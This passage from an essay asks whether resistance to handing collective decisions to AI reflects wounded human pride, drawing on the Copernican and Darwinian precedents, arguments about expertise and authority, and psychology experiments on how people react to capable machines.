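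Azaroff's reply is a fair reminder of the Church's part in the story, but he never says that anyone's pride was hurt. The conservatism he describes is a rival explanation, and it is awkward for the demotion story because the system these people refused to give up put them at the bottom of the universe.

### Darwin and the rank of human beings

Darwin is a better precedent than Copernicus. He expected to offend people, and in *The Descent of Man* (1871) he said that only "natural prejudice" and "arrogance" made them reluctant to accept that they share ancestors with other animals. New Statesman's *How Charles Darwin humbled mankind* (2026) quotes these words and adds that he destroyed humanity's apparent dignity "in an instant".

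Some of Darwin's opponents did complain about a loss of rank, whereas the Copernican story lacks such testimony from an opponent writing at the time. Samuel Wilberforce, the Bishop of Oxford, reviewed *On the Origin of Species* in 1860 and objected to "the degrading notion of the brute origin" of a being made in God's image. But he also had religious doctrines to protect, including free will, the Fall and redemption. He insisted that his case against Darwin was purely scientific, and most of the review does consist of scientific objections.

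Other critics had technical reasons. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that the earth was too young for natural selection to have produced the species alive today. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued that interbreeding would dilute any useful new trait until it disappeared. Both were wrong, because Thomson didn't know about radioactivity or the movement of heat inside the earth, and Jenkin didn't know how inheritance works. But neither argument depends on humanity's rank. The historian James Moore, in *The Post-Darwinian Controversies* (1979), argued that some theologically conservative Protestants accepted natural selection more easily than liberal ones did. That is surprising if wounded pride was the main obstacle, since the liberals were generally more willing to revise what their churches taught about human origins.

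Many Victorians also found evolution flattering. In *Descent of Man*, Darwin granted that the difference between people and their nearest relatives is "immense in mental power". He ended the book by writing that man may be excused for feeling "some pride" at having risen to the top of the organic scale, and that this rise gives hope of a still higher destiny. The Scottish evangelist Henry Drummond titled his book on evolution *The Ascent of Man* (1894). In *The Non-Darwinian Revolution* (1988), the historian Peter Bowler argued that most Victorians who accepted evolution thought of it as purposeful progress, with humanity as its goal. They found it much harder to accept natural selection, which has no goal.

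Evolution therefore did offend some people's sense of rank, but it flattered others, and religion and science gave people separate reasons to resist it.

### Whether psychoanalysis was a blow

The evidence for Freud's third blow is weaker, and his own essay supplies almost none of it. The idea that much of the mind is unconscious was already popular, and Eduard von Hartmann's *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869) had gone through many editions before Freud published anything on the subject. In *The Discovery of the Unconscious* (1970), the historian Henri Ellenberger argued that the hostile reception Freud remembered was largely a legend, and that his early work received considerable respectful attention. Some readers were certainly offended, especially by what Freud said about children's sexuality, but people can find such claims obscene without feeling humbled by the idea of an unconscious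 mind.

### A humiliation that flatters

If the Copernican story is mostly wrong, it is strange that people are so fond of it, since it seems to insult them. Fontenelle's dialogue suggests a reason. When a marquise remarks that Copernicus "had no great kindness for the Earth", the philosopher teaching her replies that he is "extremely pleased with him" for humbling the vanity of mankind. The philosopher obviously doesn't feel humbled himself, and he enjoys having seen through other people's vanity.

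Stoffel explains this as a change in the basis of human dignity. In the story, the ancients owed their dignity to their place in the universe, which God had given them and which they had done nothing to earn. The moderns lost that place, but in losing it they discovered that they had the courage and intelligence to find out the truth. Their dignity now rested on intelligence, which seemed a much better basis because it was their own achievement. The story thus lets people admit a humiliation and come out prouder than before. Danielson likewise says that the supposed dethronement "actually enthrones us modern 'scientific' humans".

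Stoffel thinks this helps to explain why people still tell the story after almost a century of refutation. He doesn't apply the explanation to everyone who tells it, since some tell it with regret and others with resignation. His explanation also has the same weakness as Freud's, because it attributes to people a pride they haven't admitted to. Fontenelle's philosopher fits the explanation very well, but a physicist who repeats the story from a textbook may simply believe it.

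People may also have come to feel the humiliation later. Stoffel says that the story is truer of the people who created and repeated it than of those who lived through the change in astronomy. Once people believed that the centre had been a privilege, some wanted it back. They claimed that the solar system lay at the centre of the galaxy and, when that failed, that the galaxy lay at the centre of the universe. If people can come to feel humbled because they have heard that they should, then repeating that AI is the fourth great blow to human pride might help make people feel humbled by it.

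### What the precedents are worth

The pattern in Freud's list is much weaker than it looks, though adding AI to the list makes AI's critics seem like the latest people to resist the truth out of pride. It is doubtful that Copernicus humbled humanity, the case of Darwin is mixed, and the claim that psychoanalysis did so rests largely on Freud's own word. The opponents of Copernicus and Darwin were wrong about the facts, but many of them had reasons unrelated to status, and the same could be true of people who resist AI authorship.

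AI could still wound people's pride even if no earlier discovery did. If Stoffel is right, many educated people now base their dignity on intelligence, and a machine that outthinks them threatens that dignity more directly than a moving earth threatened a medieval Christian's. The history of astronomy can't show whether they feel that threat or whether it makes them less willing to let AI make decisions; that requires evidence of how people respond to AI.

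## Whether losing first place in intelligence is a different kind of loss

Even if Copernicus, Darwin and Freud really did humble people, AI might not belong in the series, because it could do things to people that the earlier discoveries could not. AI systems may become more intelligent than any person, but humanity's loss of first place in intelligence would not by itself put AI in charge. In Turing's radio talk, the machines are cleverer than people, but people can still switch them off. AI authorship begins only when people let AI systems make the decisions, or can no longer keep those decisions for themselves.

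| Point of comparison | Copernicus, Darwin and Freud | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, or change in the world? | Discovery of something that, if true, had always been so | A change, though it may also reveal something about intelligence that was always so |
| Self-image, or power? | Mainly self-image | Self-image, and also power if AI makes the decisions |
| Unavoidable, or chosen? | Unavoidable, since nobody's decision could alter the facts | Chosen, though competition makes it hard for anyone to choose differently alone |
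| Nature, or particular people? | Nature, which scientists described | Companies, investors and engineers |
| Effect on human control | None | A possible loss of control |

AI companies give people a target for their anger that Darwin's readers lacked. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, compare AI developers to the railway builders and robber barons of nineteenth-century America, who captured scarce resources and left others poorer. They also describe people who feel a loss of control when companies impose AI on them without consent, and whose first instinct is to reject all of it. They offer no measurements, but the reaction is familiar, and people have it even to new office software that threatens nobody's rank.

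Power and choice matter most in the comparison, because they affect what a person who resists is actually doing.

### The case for continuity

The best argument for adding AI to Freud's series of blows is that it reveals something that was already true. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, write that each blow displaced humanity, or the individual ego, from "an assumed position of sovereignty". Following Bratton, they suggest that AI may do the same by making people realise that intelligence isn't tied to the human form. If they are right, it was always possible for something other than a brain to be intelligent, just as the earth was moving before anyone knew it.

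Some reactions to AI also look like old reactions to science. Klowden and Tao describe people who give human thought a special status that no machine could earn, however well it performed. They compare this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of finding God in whatever science has not yet explained, which leaves a smaller role for God as science explains more. People who choose a new test of intelligence whenever AI passes one are similarly left with fewer abilities to call uniquely human.

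A defender of continuity can add that the earlier discoveries did shift power. As astronomy and biology advanced, churches lost much of their authority to settle questions about nature. But none of the discoveries Freud listed took decisions away from human beings altogether. The churches' authority passed to other people, and a bishop who accepted Darwin could still run his diocese.

The argument for continuity is therefore strong as an explanation of why people mind losing rank. Someone who hates the thought that a machine is cleverer than any human may feel much as Bishop Wilberforce did about descent from animals. The argument is much weaker as an explanation of why people refuse to let AI author the future, since a person can accept everything Pollak and colleagues say about intelligence and still have to decide who should govern.

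### One planet among several

Klowden, who studies art, and Tao, a mathematician, suggest a way to accept the loss of rank without despair. They consider a future in which AI matches or beats human experts at every practical task. People might then insist that human thought is special anyway, declare it obsolete, or treat mathematics and art as pure technique, so that it no longer matters who does the work. Klowden and Tao propose a position between these extremes, which they call a Copernican view of intelligence.

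Astronomers learned to treat the earth as one planet among countless others, subject to the same laws of physics. People went on caring more about the earth than about Neptune, and they had no reason to stop. Klowden and Tao argue that people can likewise accept that human and artificial intelligence belong to the same category, stop arguing over which is at the centre, and still put human concerns first. Their history is close to the popular story that historians dispute, but their proposal doesn't depend on it.

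Putting human concerns first is a sensible answer to wounded pride, but it doesn't settle who should decide humanity's future. Two people could both accept it, and agree completely about humanity's rank, but still disagree about who should be in charge. One wants AI to run the hospitals, the courts and eventually the government, because AI would look after human concerns better. The other wants people to run these things, because running their own affairs is one of the concerns that come first.

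The analogy also leaves out the difficult part, which is deciding how much authority to give AI, because planets don't govern one another. Klowden and Tao write that people are "discovering (or creating)" other planets of intelligence, and "creating" matters a great deal here, since whoever creates an intelligence has some say in what it may do. They do warn against delegating everything, because human abilities might decay until people could no longer monitor, control or even understand the AI systems that ran their civilisation. That is a fear of harm, and someone who rejected the Copernican view could share it.

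### Knowing best and being in charge

Even if AI is plainly superior to humans, it doesn't follow that AI should rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from superior knowledge the expert/boss fallacy. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he answers the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He says that if knowing best were enough, whether Catholics may rule everyone else would depend only on whether their beliefs were true. Estlund thinks expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including people who are mistaken about other things. He doubts that any claim of the form "we know and you don't" would meet this standard.

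Estlund doesn't object to all authority. He wrote in another Cato Unbound post that some people may have a satisfactory answer to his question, but that "because I know best" isn't one. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" seemed a far better answer than "because there are more of us".

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives Caplan's side some support. His "service conception" holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which considers rule by AI far beyond human ability, points out that people need only assess such an authority's track record, not understand its reasoning. A reliable AI might well qualify. But Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than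 deciding correctly. Supporters and opponents of handover disagree about whether humanity's future is one of those matters, and showing that AI is more intelligent would not settle the disagreement.

A very large gap in intelligence could be a reason not to hand authority over to AI. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation among relative equals. If everyone regarded an AI as superintelligent, nobody would seem qualified to challenge it, and people would defer to it blindly. Raz's point about track records partly answers this, since patients who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still notice how many of the surgeon's patients die. Track records are less useful for decisions about the distant future, because the results arrive too late to help anyone choose. The argument's premise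 is that humans are less intelligent than the AI, so the person making it can hardly be protecting a belief in human superiority.

### Refusing without denying

People who disliked Copernicus's theory could dispute it, ignore it or, if they had the power, ban the book, but they couldn't stop the earth going round the sun. The theory was a claim about the facts, so if it was true, anyone who rejected it was wrong.

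Refusing AI authorship is a decision about what to do. Someone can say that AI is cleverer than all of us and that we should still make our own laws, without contradicting any fact about AI. The decision may be foolish, or even cruel if AI would have saved many lives, but it can't be false. Proof of AI's abilities would refute someone who denies them, but not someone who accepts them and still refuses AI authorship. This makes the comparison with Copernicus's opponents much weaker, because they were mistaken about astronomy.

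An obvious reply is that people have no real choice. Klowden and Tao describe the competition to adopt AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm gains by adopting AI quickly whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would be better off taking more care. The result is a "Faustian bargain" in which people give AI increasing access to their data and decisions in return for efficiency. Individuals will also find it harder to opt out as their colleagues, students and employers adopt AI. Klowden and Tao think nobody can reverse the spread of AI.

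Klowden and Tao are talking about the technology, though, and people can have a technology without letting it make the final decisions. A country that couldn't uninvent AI could still require a human judge to decide every criminal case. Competition might lead countries to drop such rules, or judges might stop daring to overrule the machine, leaving the rule in place only on paper. Even then, the pressure would come from other people's choices, and a law or treaty can sometimes relieve that kind of pressure, whereas no treaty could have stopped the earth from moving. Klowden and Tao themselves say that society hasn't yet reached a point it can't get out of.

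If the handover to AI is now inevitable, objecting to it would no more prevent it than objecting to the earth's motion would stop the earth. People could still reasonably regret it, as they regret a lost war, without denying that they had lost.

### When people were not the cleverest

The belief that humans are supreme in intelligence is relatively recent. Medieval Christians thought that angels were more intelligent than people, and that there were a great many of them. Freud's series instead gives the impression that humanity has always thought itself supreme and has gradually learned better.

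C. S. Lewis describes this picture in *The Discarded Image* (1964), his introduction to the medieval view of the universe. Pseudo-Dionysius, a Syrian writer of about the year 500, arranged the angels in nine orders, and only the lowest few dealt with human beings. Lewis observes that modern people, who think in terms of evolution, imagine humanity at the top of a staircase, whereas medieval people imagined themselves at the bottom of one. The twelfth-century poet Alan of Lille compared the universe to a city, with God in the central castle, the angels as his knights, and human beings living outside the wall.

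In the *Summa Theologica*, Thomas Aquinas calls the human intellect "the lowest in the order of intelligence". It starts out like a blank tablet and has to reach the truth by argument, one step at a time, whereas an angel always understands everything it is able to understand. But Aquinas thought the human soul was more perfect than anything else in the lower world, so medieval people could still feel superior to every creature they were likely to meet.

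Angels never took people's jobs, and belief in them may have been painless because it was abstract. Freud said that people had spared Schopenhauer for the same reason, since he made his point abstractly. Lewis's evidence comes mostly from books, which can't show how often ordinary people thought about angels.

Even so, many people thought well of themselves without believing that they were the cleverest beings in creation. Lovejoy argued that their self-esteem rested on their religion. If Stoffel is right that intelligence became the basis of human dignity only in modern times, then AI threatens a fairly recent basis for dignity, and one that not everybody has adopted. Many people may still believe in beings cleverer than humans, since about seven in ten American adults said in a 2023 AP-NORC poll that they believed in angels.

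Aquinas thought that rank and rule went together, so opponents of handover can't cite him as a medieval Christian who accepted a low rank but insisted on self-government. He argues in *Summa Contra Gentiles* that higher intellects must govern lower ones, because they share more fully in the divine wisdom that governs everything. He applies the same principle to human society, where "men pre-eminent in understanding naturally take the command" (in the chapter *Of the Subordination of Men one to another*), and to people's rule over animals. The case for handing power to a superior AI is a version of this much older argument.

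People who think humans may rule animals because humans are more intelligent will find it hard to explain why a more intelligent AI may not rule humans. On their view, losing first place in intelligence would weaken the human claim to power. But modern democracies long ago stopped treating intelligence as a basis for power among humans, and nobody loses the vote for being less clever than a neighbour. Citizens who refuse AI authorship can say that they are treating AI as they already treat clever people, whose intelligence gives them no right to rule.

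Aquinas didn't think that intelligence alone was a reason to follow a being. He held that devils were fallen angels who had kept all their natural intelligence, yet a Christian had a duty to resist them. Nobody would call that resistance wounded pride. The good angels are a closer parallel to a fully aligned AI, and Christians did accept their guidance. But an angel acted as God's minister, and Aquinas thought that it could only persuade a human will, not move it directly. An AI company can't assure people that its AI serves God or that it can influence them only by persuasion.

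*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) uses this history against AI, calling the prospect "a Middle Ages in reverse". People would again receive knowledge from a nonhuman authority, through a new clergy whose language the laity can't read. Unlike the old authority, which was a higher mind, the new one is, according to the essay, no mind at all, so it can dictate but cannot judge. The claim that AI has no mind is a form of denial and could turn out to be wrong. The complaint about the clergy would still hold, because it concerns the people who own and interpret the machines.

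### Whether the motive could still be the same

A critic can accept all these differences and still argue that people might resist AI authorship out of vanity. AI may have consequences that Copernicus's theory lacked, but those consequences may not be why people resist it. A father whose daughter takes over the family firm might lose his salary and his power to hire and fire, yet fight her only because he can't bear to be second.

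The difference in consequences makes resistance much weaker evidence of pride, although the critic is right that it doesn't rule pride out. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a population is proud of human supremacy. If a discovery hurts only pride, perhaps 60% of the proud people and 10% of the others resist it. Someone who resists is then proud with a probability of 60/(60 + 10), or about 86%. Now suppose that the change also threatens people's control over their lives, so that 60% of the proud people and 55% of the others resist. The probability falls to 60/(60 + 55), or about 52%, which is hardly more than the 50% an observer would have assumed without knowing who resisted. Resistance is less informative in the second case because people who aren't proud now have reasons to resist too.

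An observer trying to detect pride would have to separate how clever an AI is from how much it decides. We would expect people who care about rank to mind a brilliant adviser even if it has no power, and people who care about governing themselves to mind a crude program that rejects visa applications with no appeal, although nobody feels outclassed by it. This comparison wouldn't separate the motives completely, since some people may want to keep control mainly for the rank it gives them.

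## Experiments on threats to human uniqueness and status

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Psychologists have since run dozens of experiments in which some people learn that machines are catching up with humanity and others learn something less troubling. Participants often come to feel that human uniqueness or their own status is at risk. But they react to this in different ways, and researchers have hardly ever asked them whether they would let a machine make decisions for everybody.

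### Two ways to cope with being outdone

Most of these experiments draw on social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979. According to the theory, people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and they judge those groups by comparing them with others. When a rival outdoes their group on a trait, they may defend the group's standing by trying harder, disputing the result or keeping the rival out of the contest. They may also come to value another trait more, which psychologists call social creativity. Richard Lalonde described an example in 1992 from an ice hockey team that kept losing. Its players admitted that their opponents were more skilful but thought they played dirtier.

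Machines may make people feel threatened in two ways. Distinctiveness threat is the sense that the line between one's own group and another is blurring, and status threat is the sense that one is losing rank. A clumsy robot with a human face might blur the line without outranking anyone, while a chess program can beat a champion without seeming human.

### What people count as essential to being human

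Lee's defeat prompted some of the earliest work. Cha, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness*, found in a preliminary study that the defeat threatened people's view of humanity as rational and refined. In three further studies, participants led to compare humans with machines were more inclined than a control group to call traits such as emotional responsiveness uniquely human, or to rate humans above machines on them. In a fourth study, people who felt that humanity was losing its distinctiveness in reasoning put more value on the emotional traits as part of being human.

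Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, at Stanford, noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories often turned to what AI still couldn't do. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, describes how they tested this. They listed ten human attributes they thought people shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people broadly confirmed the division. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable traits of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human.

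People who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than people who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that those who read about AI would rate the shared attributes as less essential, but they didn't. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. In one of them, just telling people that AI was improving produced the pattern.

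Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Unity without uniformity*, found a similar shift in China when they drew people's attention to generative AI. The shift was stronger in people with anthropocentric beliefs, which put humans at the centre of things. The wounded-pride explanation would predict this, since those people have the most to lose from a rival.

But Santoro and Monin's participants could have answered as they did without hurt pride. After reading an article about AI, a person may take "essential to being human" to mean "what makes humans different from AI". Similarly, someone who has just read about penguins might say that flying is essential to being a swallow, without feeling any loyalty to swallows. Santoro and Monin checked whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that participants were sincerely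 drawing a contrast rather than defending humanity.

People also don't simply value whatever machines can't do. Lewis (2025), in *Great Work*, summarises nine studies in which Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki told 2,320 people about the threat of automation or measured how much they felt it. Those who felt more threatened prioritised creative skills over technical and social ones when preparing for a career. According to PsyPost's *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*, competition from foreign workers did not have this effect, and the threat of automation did not lead people to prioritise social skills in the same way. Participants apparently thought creativity would work well alongside AI. Someone with no feelings about humanity's rank could sensibly make the same calculation about jobs.

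### Whether people downgrade what machines can do

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025, *BMC Psychology*) seems to contradict Santoro and Monin. It reports three experiments on "agency" with 920 Chinese participants. Agency here means the capacity to think and act, including planning and communicating, not authority over other people.

In the first experiment, researchers split 240 people into three groups. One group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1 ("more essential for robots") to 7 ("more essential for humans"). The average rating was 4.65 among people who had read about capable robots, 5.01 in the control group and 5.20 among people who had read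 about limited ones. The difference between the two groups of readers was 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider a medium effect.

The second experiment, with 350 people, added a measure of distinctiveness threat. Participants said, for example, how far they agreed that the differences between machines and humans had become "increasingly flimsy". Reading about capable robots raised this sense of threat by 0.84 standard deviations and lowered the rating of agency by about 0.48. It had no clear effect on ratings of the capacity to feel. The researchers also estimated how much of the fall in the agency rating came through the sense of threat. The estimate was small (-0.08), and its 95% confidence interval (-0.18 to -0.01) only just excluded zero.

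In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change how threatened participants felt directly. All 330 participants read about progress in robotics. Half then read that robots' behaviour was enough to show that they had humanlike agency, while the others read that it wasn't, because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The first version made people feel much more threatened, by 1.39 standard deviations, but lowered the rating of agency by only about 0.23. If feeling threatened does change what people value, the effect is weak.

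The Chinese researchers suggest that Santoro and Monin found no downgrading because they asked about traits that people have long attributed to machines, such as doing computations and detecting sounds. People may never have thought those traits very important, so the ratings had little room to fall. This can't be the whole explanation, because Santoro and Monin's shared traits also included using language, using logic and communicating, and the Chinese participants rated communication too. Morality fits the explanation even less well. Santoro and Monin counted it among the distinctive traits, whose importance rose, while the Chinese researchers counted it as part of agency, whose importance fell.

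The wording of the questions probably explains more of the difference. Santoro and Monin asked how essential each attribute was to being human, whereas the Chinese researchers asked whether each ability was more essential for humans or for robots. A participant in the Chinese study could therefore give a lower rating just by seeing an ability as more essential for robots. Someone who learns that ChatGPT plans and communicates might reasonably conclude that these abilities are essential to ChatGPT and still consider them as essential to people as before. Average ratings in the first experiment stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants still leaned towards calling agency more essential for humans.

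Santoro and Monin's result therefore deserves more weight on this point, but it may be out of date. They collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, when people could more easily assume that machines only seemed to use language. A researcher could resolve the disagreement by showing the Chinese materials to people in several countries and then asking them Santoro and Monin's question.

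### Disliking what machines make

Experiments on art come closer to measuring an emotional reaction. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who saw the same artworks with different labels. Participants liked a work less and thought it less creative when it was labelled as made by AI. This bias was stronger in people who believed that creativity is uniquely human. Millet and colleagues interpret it as a defence of the belief that humans are unique, which AI threatens because artistic creativity was one of the last abilities people could claim as their own.

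The bias against AI art seems real. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes Alwin de Rooij's review of nearly 200 results from earlier studies. The review found that an AI label changes even how viewers perceive an image's colour and brightness. It is less clear that the bias protects anyone's pride. Someone who sincerely believes that only humans can create will infer that an AI picture isn't creative, even if their pride isn't at stake. Other people may value a painting for the effort behind it, or because somebody was trying to tell them something.

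Wang (2026), in *Defending Human Identity*, tested the defensive motive in ten studies, which she presented at a psychology convention in Barcelona in May 2026. She found that zero-sum beliefs, which hold that any gain for AI is a loss for humanity, cause aversion to AI by making it seem a greater threat to human identity. People then defend themselves by denying that AI is competent and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI was superior and on tasks that humans and AI share, and weaker on dangerous tasks.

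Wang's findings support the wounded-pride explanation better than anything else in this literature, because they connect superiority, a threat to identity and resistance in a single account. But they concern resistance to adopting AI rather than to being governed by it. The finding about dangerous tasks also suggests that people are less defensive about jobs they would rather not do themselves, such as defusing a bomb.

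Related studies point to loss of autonomy, the capacity to start and carry out actions independently, as a motive separate from rank. In *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology*, Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis analysed data from 39,004 people in surveys, experiments and a field study on social media. Most of the people they surveyed thought that when a technology gains autonomy, they lose some of their own. This belief made them less willing to adopt the technology. An earlier paper from the same project, *Zero-Sum Beliefs in Autonomy Influence Consumer Perception and Use of Autonomous Products* (Goergen, Nyilasy and de Bellis, 2023), applies the idea to consumer goods. A self-driving car can take decisions away from its owner even if the owner is the better driver, so losing autonomy needn't involve losing rank.

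Nyilasy and colleagues reduced the aversion by aligning the technology's goals with people's own. This suggests that a fully aligned AI might not face widespread refusal, though people may be much more relaxed about sharing control of a car than of a country.

### Feeling outranked and wanting to work together anyway

In two experiments reported in *Head and Heart*, Grundke (2023) found that people who felt more outranked by machines were more willing to work with them. Grundke had predicted the opposite, as we would expect if wounded pride makes people turn away from machines.

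In Grundke's first experiment, 104 students in Germany each joined a video call with NAO, a small humanoid robot, to work on 40 word puzzles from an intelligence test in five timed rounds. Whoever contributed more would get priority in a raffle for €25. Grundke rigged the feedback, telling half the students that the robot had contributed 80% of the solutions and the other half that they had contributed 80% themselves. All the students then answered questions about status threat, such as whether "this robot will have higher status at work than I will have", and about whether they would want to interact with the robot.

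Students who had apparently lost to the robot felt more threatened than those who had apparently won, averaging 3.64 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale, a large difference of 0.89 standard deviations. But the two groups were about equally willing to interact with the robot. Across all the students, those who felt more threatened were slightly more willing to interact with it (a correlation of 0.22).

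Grundke wondered whether the NAO robot's cute, childlike looks had charmed participants, so she repeated the experiment online with 589 people and an AI that had no body. Losing to the AI still raised status threat, though by less (0.40 standard deviations), and threat was still associated with more willingness to interact (a correlation of 0.27). This time the losers were clearly more willing than the winners (4.79 against 4.12). The best predictor of willingness was how useful people thought the AI was (a correlation of 0.68). A very capable AI is both useful and threatening, which explains much of the odd link between threat and willingness. Once Grundke took usefulness into account, status threat on its own no longer clearly explained why losing made people more willing.

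People who felt more threatened also tended to have less favourable attitudes to AI in general (a correlation of -0.24). They reported those attitudes before the task began, so losing can't have caused the attitudes. Grundke's participants could evidently be wary of AI, feel outranked by one and still want its help, so their dislike of AI did not mean they would refuse to rely on it.

The threat scores were low, however. Even the people who had lost averaged below 4, the midpoint of the scale. The questions also partly measured what people expected to happen to their status, and someone can expect a machine to gain status at work without minding much. They concerned personal status in a job, not humanity's place in the world. Grundke also had no group that lost to another person, so her experiments can't show that being outdone by a machine feels different from being outdone by a colleague.

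Willingness to interact with a machine is different from willingness to obey it. Grundke suggests that people may welcome a machine that makes recommendations while leaving the final decision to a human, but reject one that replaces them. Her machines only solved puzzles, so she couldn't test this.

### Turning to other people for order

Some researchers have studied how the threat from machines changes the way people treat one another. *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* (2026), in the *European Journal of Social Psychology*, reports three experiments with 1,128 Chinese participants. Feng Yu and his co-authors predicted that robots would make people feel less in control of their lives, and that they would compensate by favouring clear social ranks, which make the world more predictable.

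In the first experiment described in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026), 270 people read an article that either warned of robots replacing human labour or dismissed robots as a fad. Those who read the warning felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred stricter hierarchies. In the second experiment, half of the 400 participants wrote about a time when they had been firmly in control of something, and among them the warning no longer increased the preference for hierarchy.

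In the third experiment, 458 people watched videos of robots either succeeding or struggling at tasks such as moving boxes and opening doors. They also read an essay describing society as either well prepared for AI, with robust laws, or disordered and unprepared. Watching capable robots made people favour hierarchy only if they had read about a disordered society.

People seem to have been reacting to a loss of control, and the results can be explained without injured pride. Experiments by the psychologist Justin Friesen also suggest this, since he increased people's preference for hierarchy by threatening their sense of personal control, without mentioning robots. It is hard to see why remembering a time when they controlled their own affairs would solve the problem if the problem were people's pride in humanity. The job losses in the articles may have caused most of the effect in the first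 two experiments. Other unsettling thoughts, such as reminders of death, might have similar effects.

Yu and his co-authors asked only about ranks among people, so we don't know whether these participants would have wanted an AI at the top of the hierarchy. People who want order when they feel powerless might accept an orderly AI government more readily, in which case the threat from machines would weaken their resistance to AI authorship.

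Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, found in eight studies that people who feel threatened by robots become more anxious about humanity's future and less willing to help others, mainly those outside their own group. If these people were defending humanity's honour against machines, one might have expected them to grow fonder of humanity instead.

### Denial, dislike or refusal

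Many of these researchers measured outcomes other than denial, dislike or refusal, usually changes in which human traits people value. Those who did measure refusal nearly always measured refusal to use a product or work with a machine.

| Research | What people reported or did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues, 2020 | Called emotional traits uniquely human, rated humans above machines on them, or valued them more | Partly denial, about emotion |
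| Santoro and Monin | Rated which traits are essential to being human | None of the three |
| Zhou and colleagues | Stressed traits that set humans apart from generative AI | None of the three |
| *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* | Rated agency as more essential for humans or for robots | None of the three |
| Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Kouchaki | Chose which skills to develop | None of the three |
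| Millet and colleagues | Liked AI art less and thought it less creative | Dislike and some denial |
| Wang | Doubted AI's competence, felt averse to it and resisted adopting it | Denial, dislike and refusal to use it |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Felt averse to adopting new technology | Dislike and refusal to use it |
| Grundke | Said whether they would interact with a machine | Refusal to work with it, which did not increase |
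| *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* | Preferred stricter ranks among people | None of the three |
| Xu and colleagues | Became less willing to help others | None of the three |

None of these researchers measured whether people would let AI decide collective matters, such as how to spend a public budget or what laws to pass. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and Livingstone (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, came a little closer by asking about support for robotics research, which is a public question. But someone can support that research and still want humans to make the laws.

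Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, including medical, legal and military ones. They traced this kind of refusal largely to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel, so much of it may rest on denial of those abilities. Their work wasn't about status, and they didn't test whether feeling outranked makes people refuse more.

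The wider literature doesn't show a general aversion to AI that pride could explain, either. Some studies find that people prefer humans and others that they prefer AI. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reviewed a large number of these studies in *AI aversion or appreciation?* and proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and don't want personal treatment. If people resisted AI because they couldn't bear to be outdone, they would like it least where it was most capable.

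### What social creativity predicts about authorship

If people want to decide humanity's future because it sets them above everything else on earth, the simple wounded-pride explanation predicts that they will hold on to the role more tightly as AI gets better at it. Social creativity suggests the opposite. Once AI governed well, people could protect their pride by deciding that governing had never been what made humans special. They would take more pride in love or humour and might give up control without much regret, as the hockey players gave up their claim to be the more skilful team.

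Pride could therefore produce either resistance or acceptance, so it explains neither unless defenders of the wounded-pride explanation say in advance when to expect each. One basis for such a prediction is social identity theory, which holds that groups tend to compete while they think the ranking could still change, and to compare themselves on other traits when it seems settled. People moved by pride should then resist AI authorship while they still believe they can prevent it, and care less about it as it comes to look inevitable.

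That prediction is testable, and one anecdote counts weakly against it. The laboratory employee who told Teslo that he saw no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI had stopped refusing it, but he still preferred a different outcome. If he had been protecting his pride through social creativity, he should have persuaded himself that human rule wasn't worth having.

How people respond to AI's progress also depends a good deal on whether they think machines can govern. Santoro and Monin's participants put more weight on morality, culture and beliefs after reading about AI. People who think deciding humanity's future mainly requires those things might value human authorship more after hearing about AI's progress, at least until AI seemed to have a good grasp of them too. Those who see governing as planning and forecasting might already value it less.

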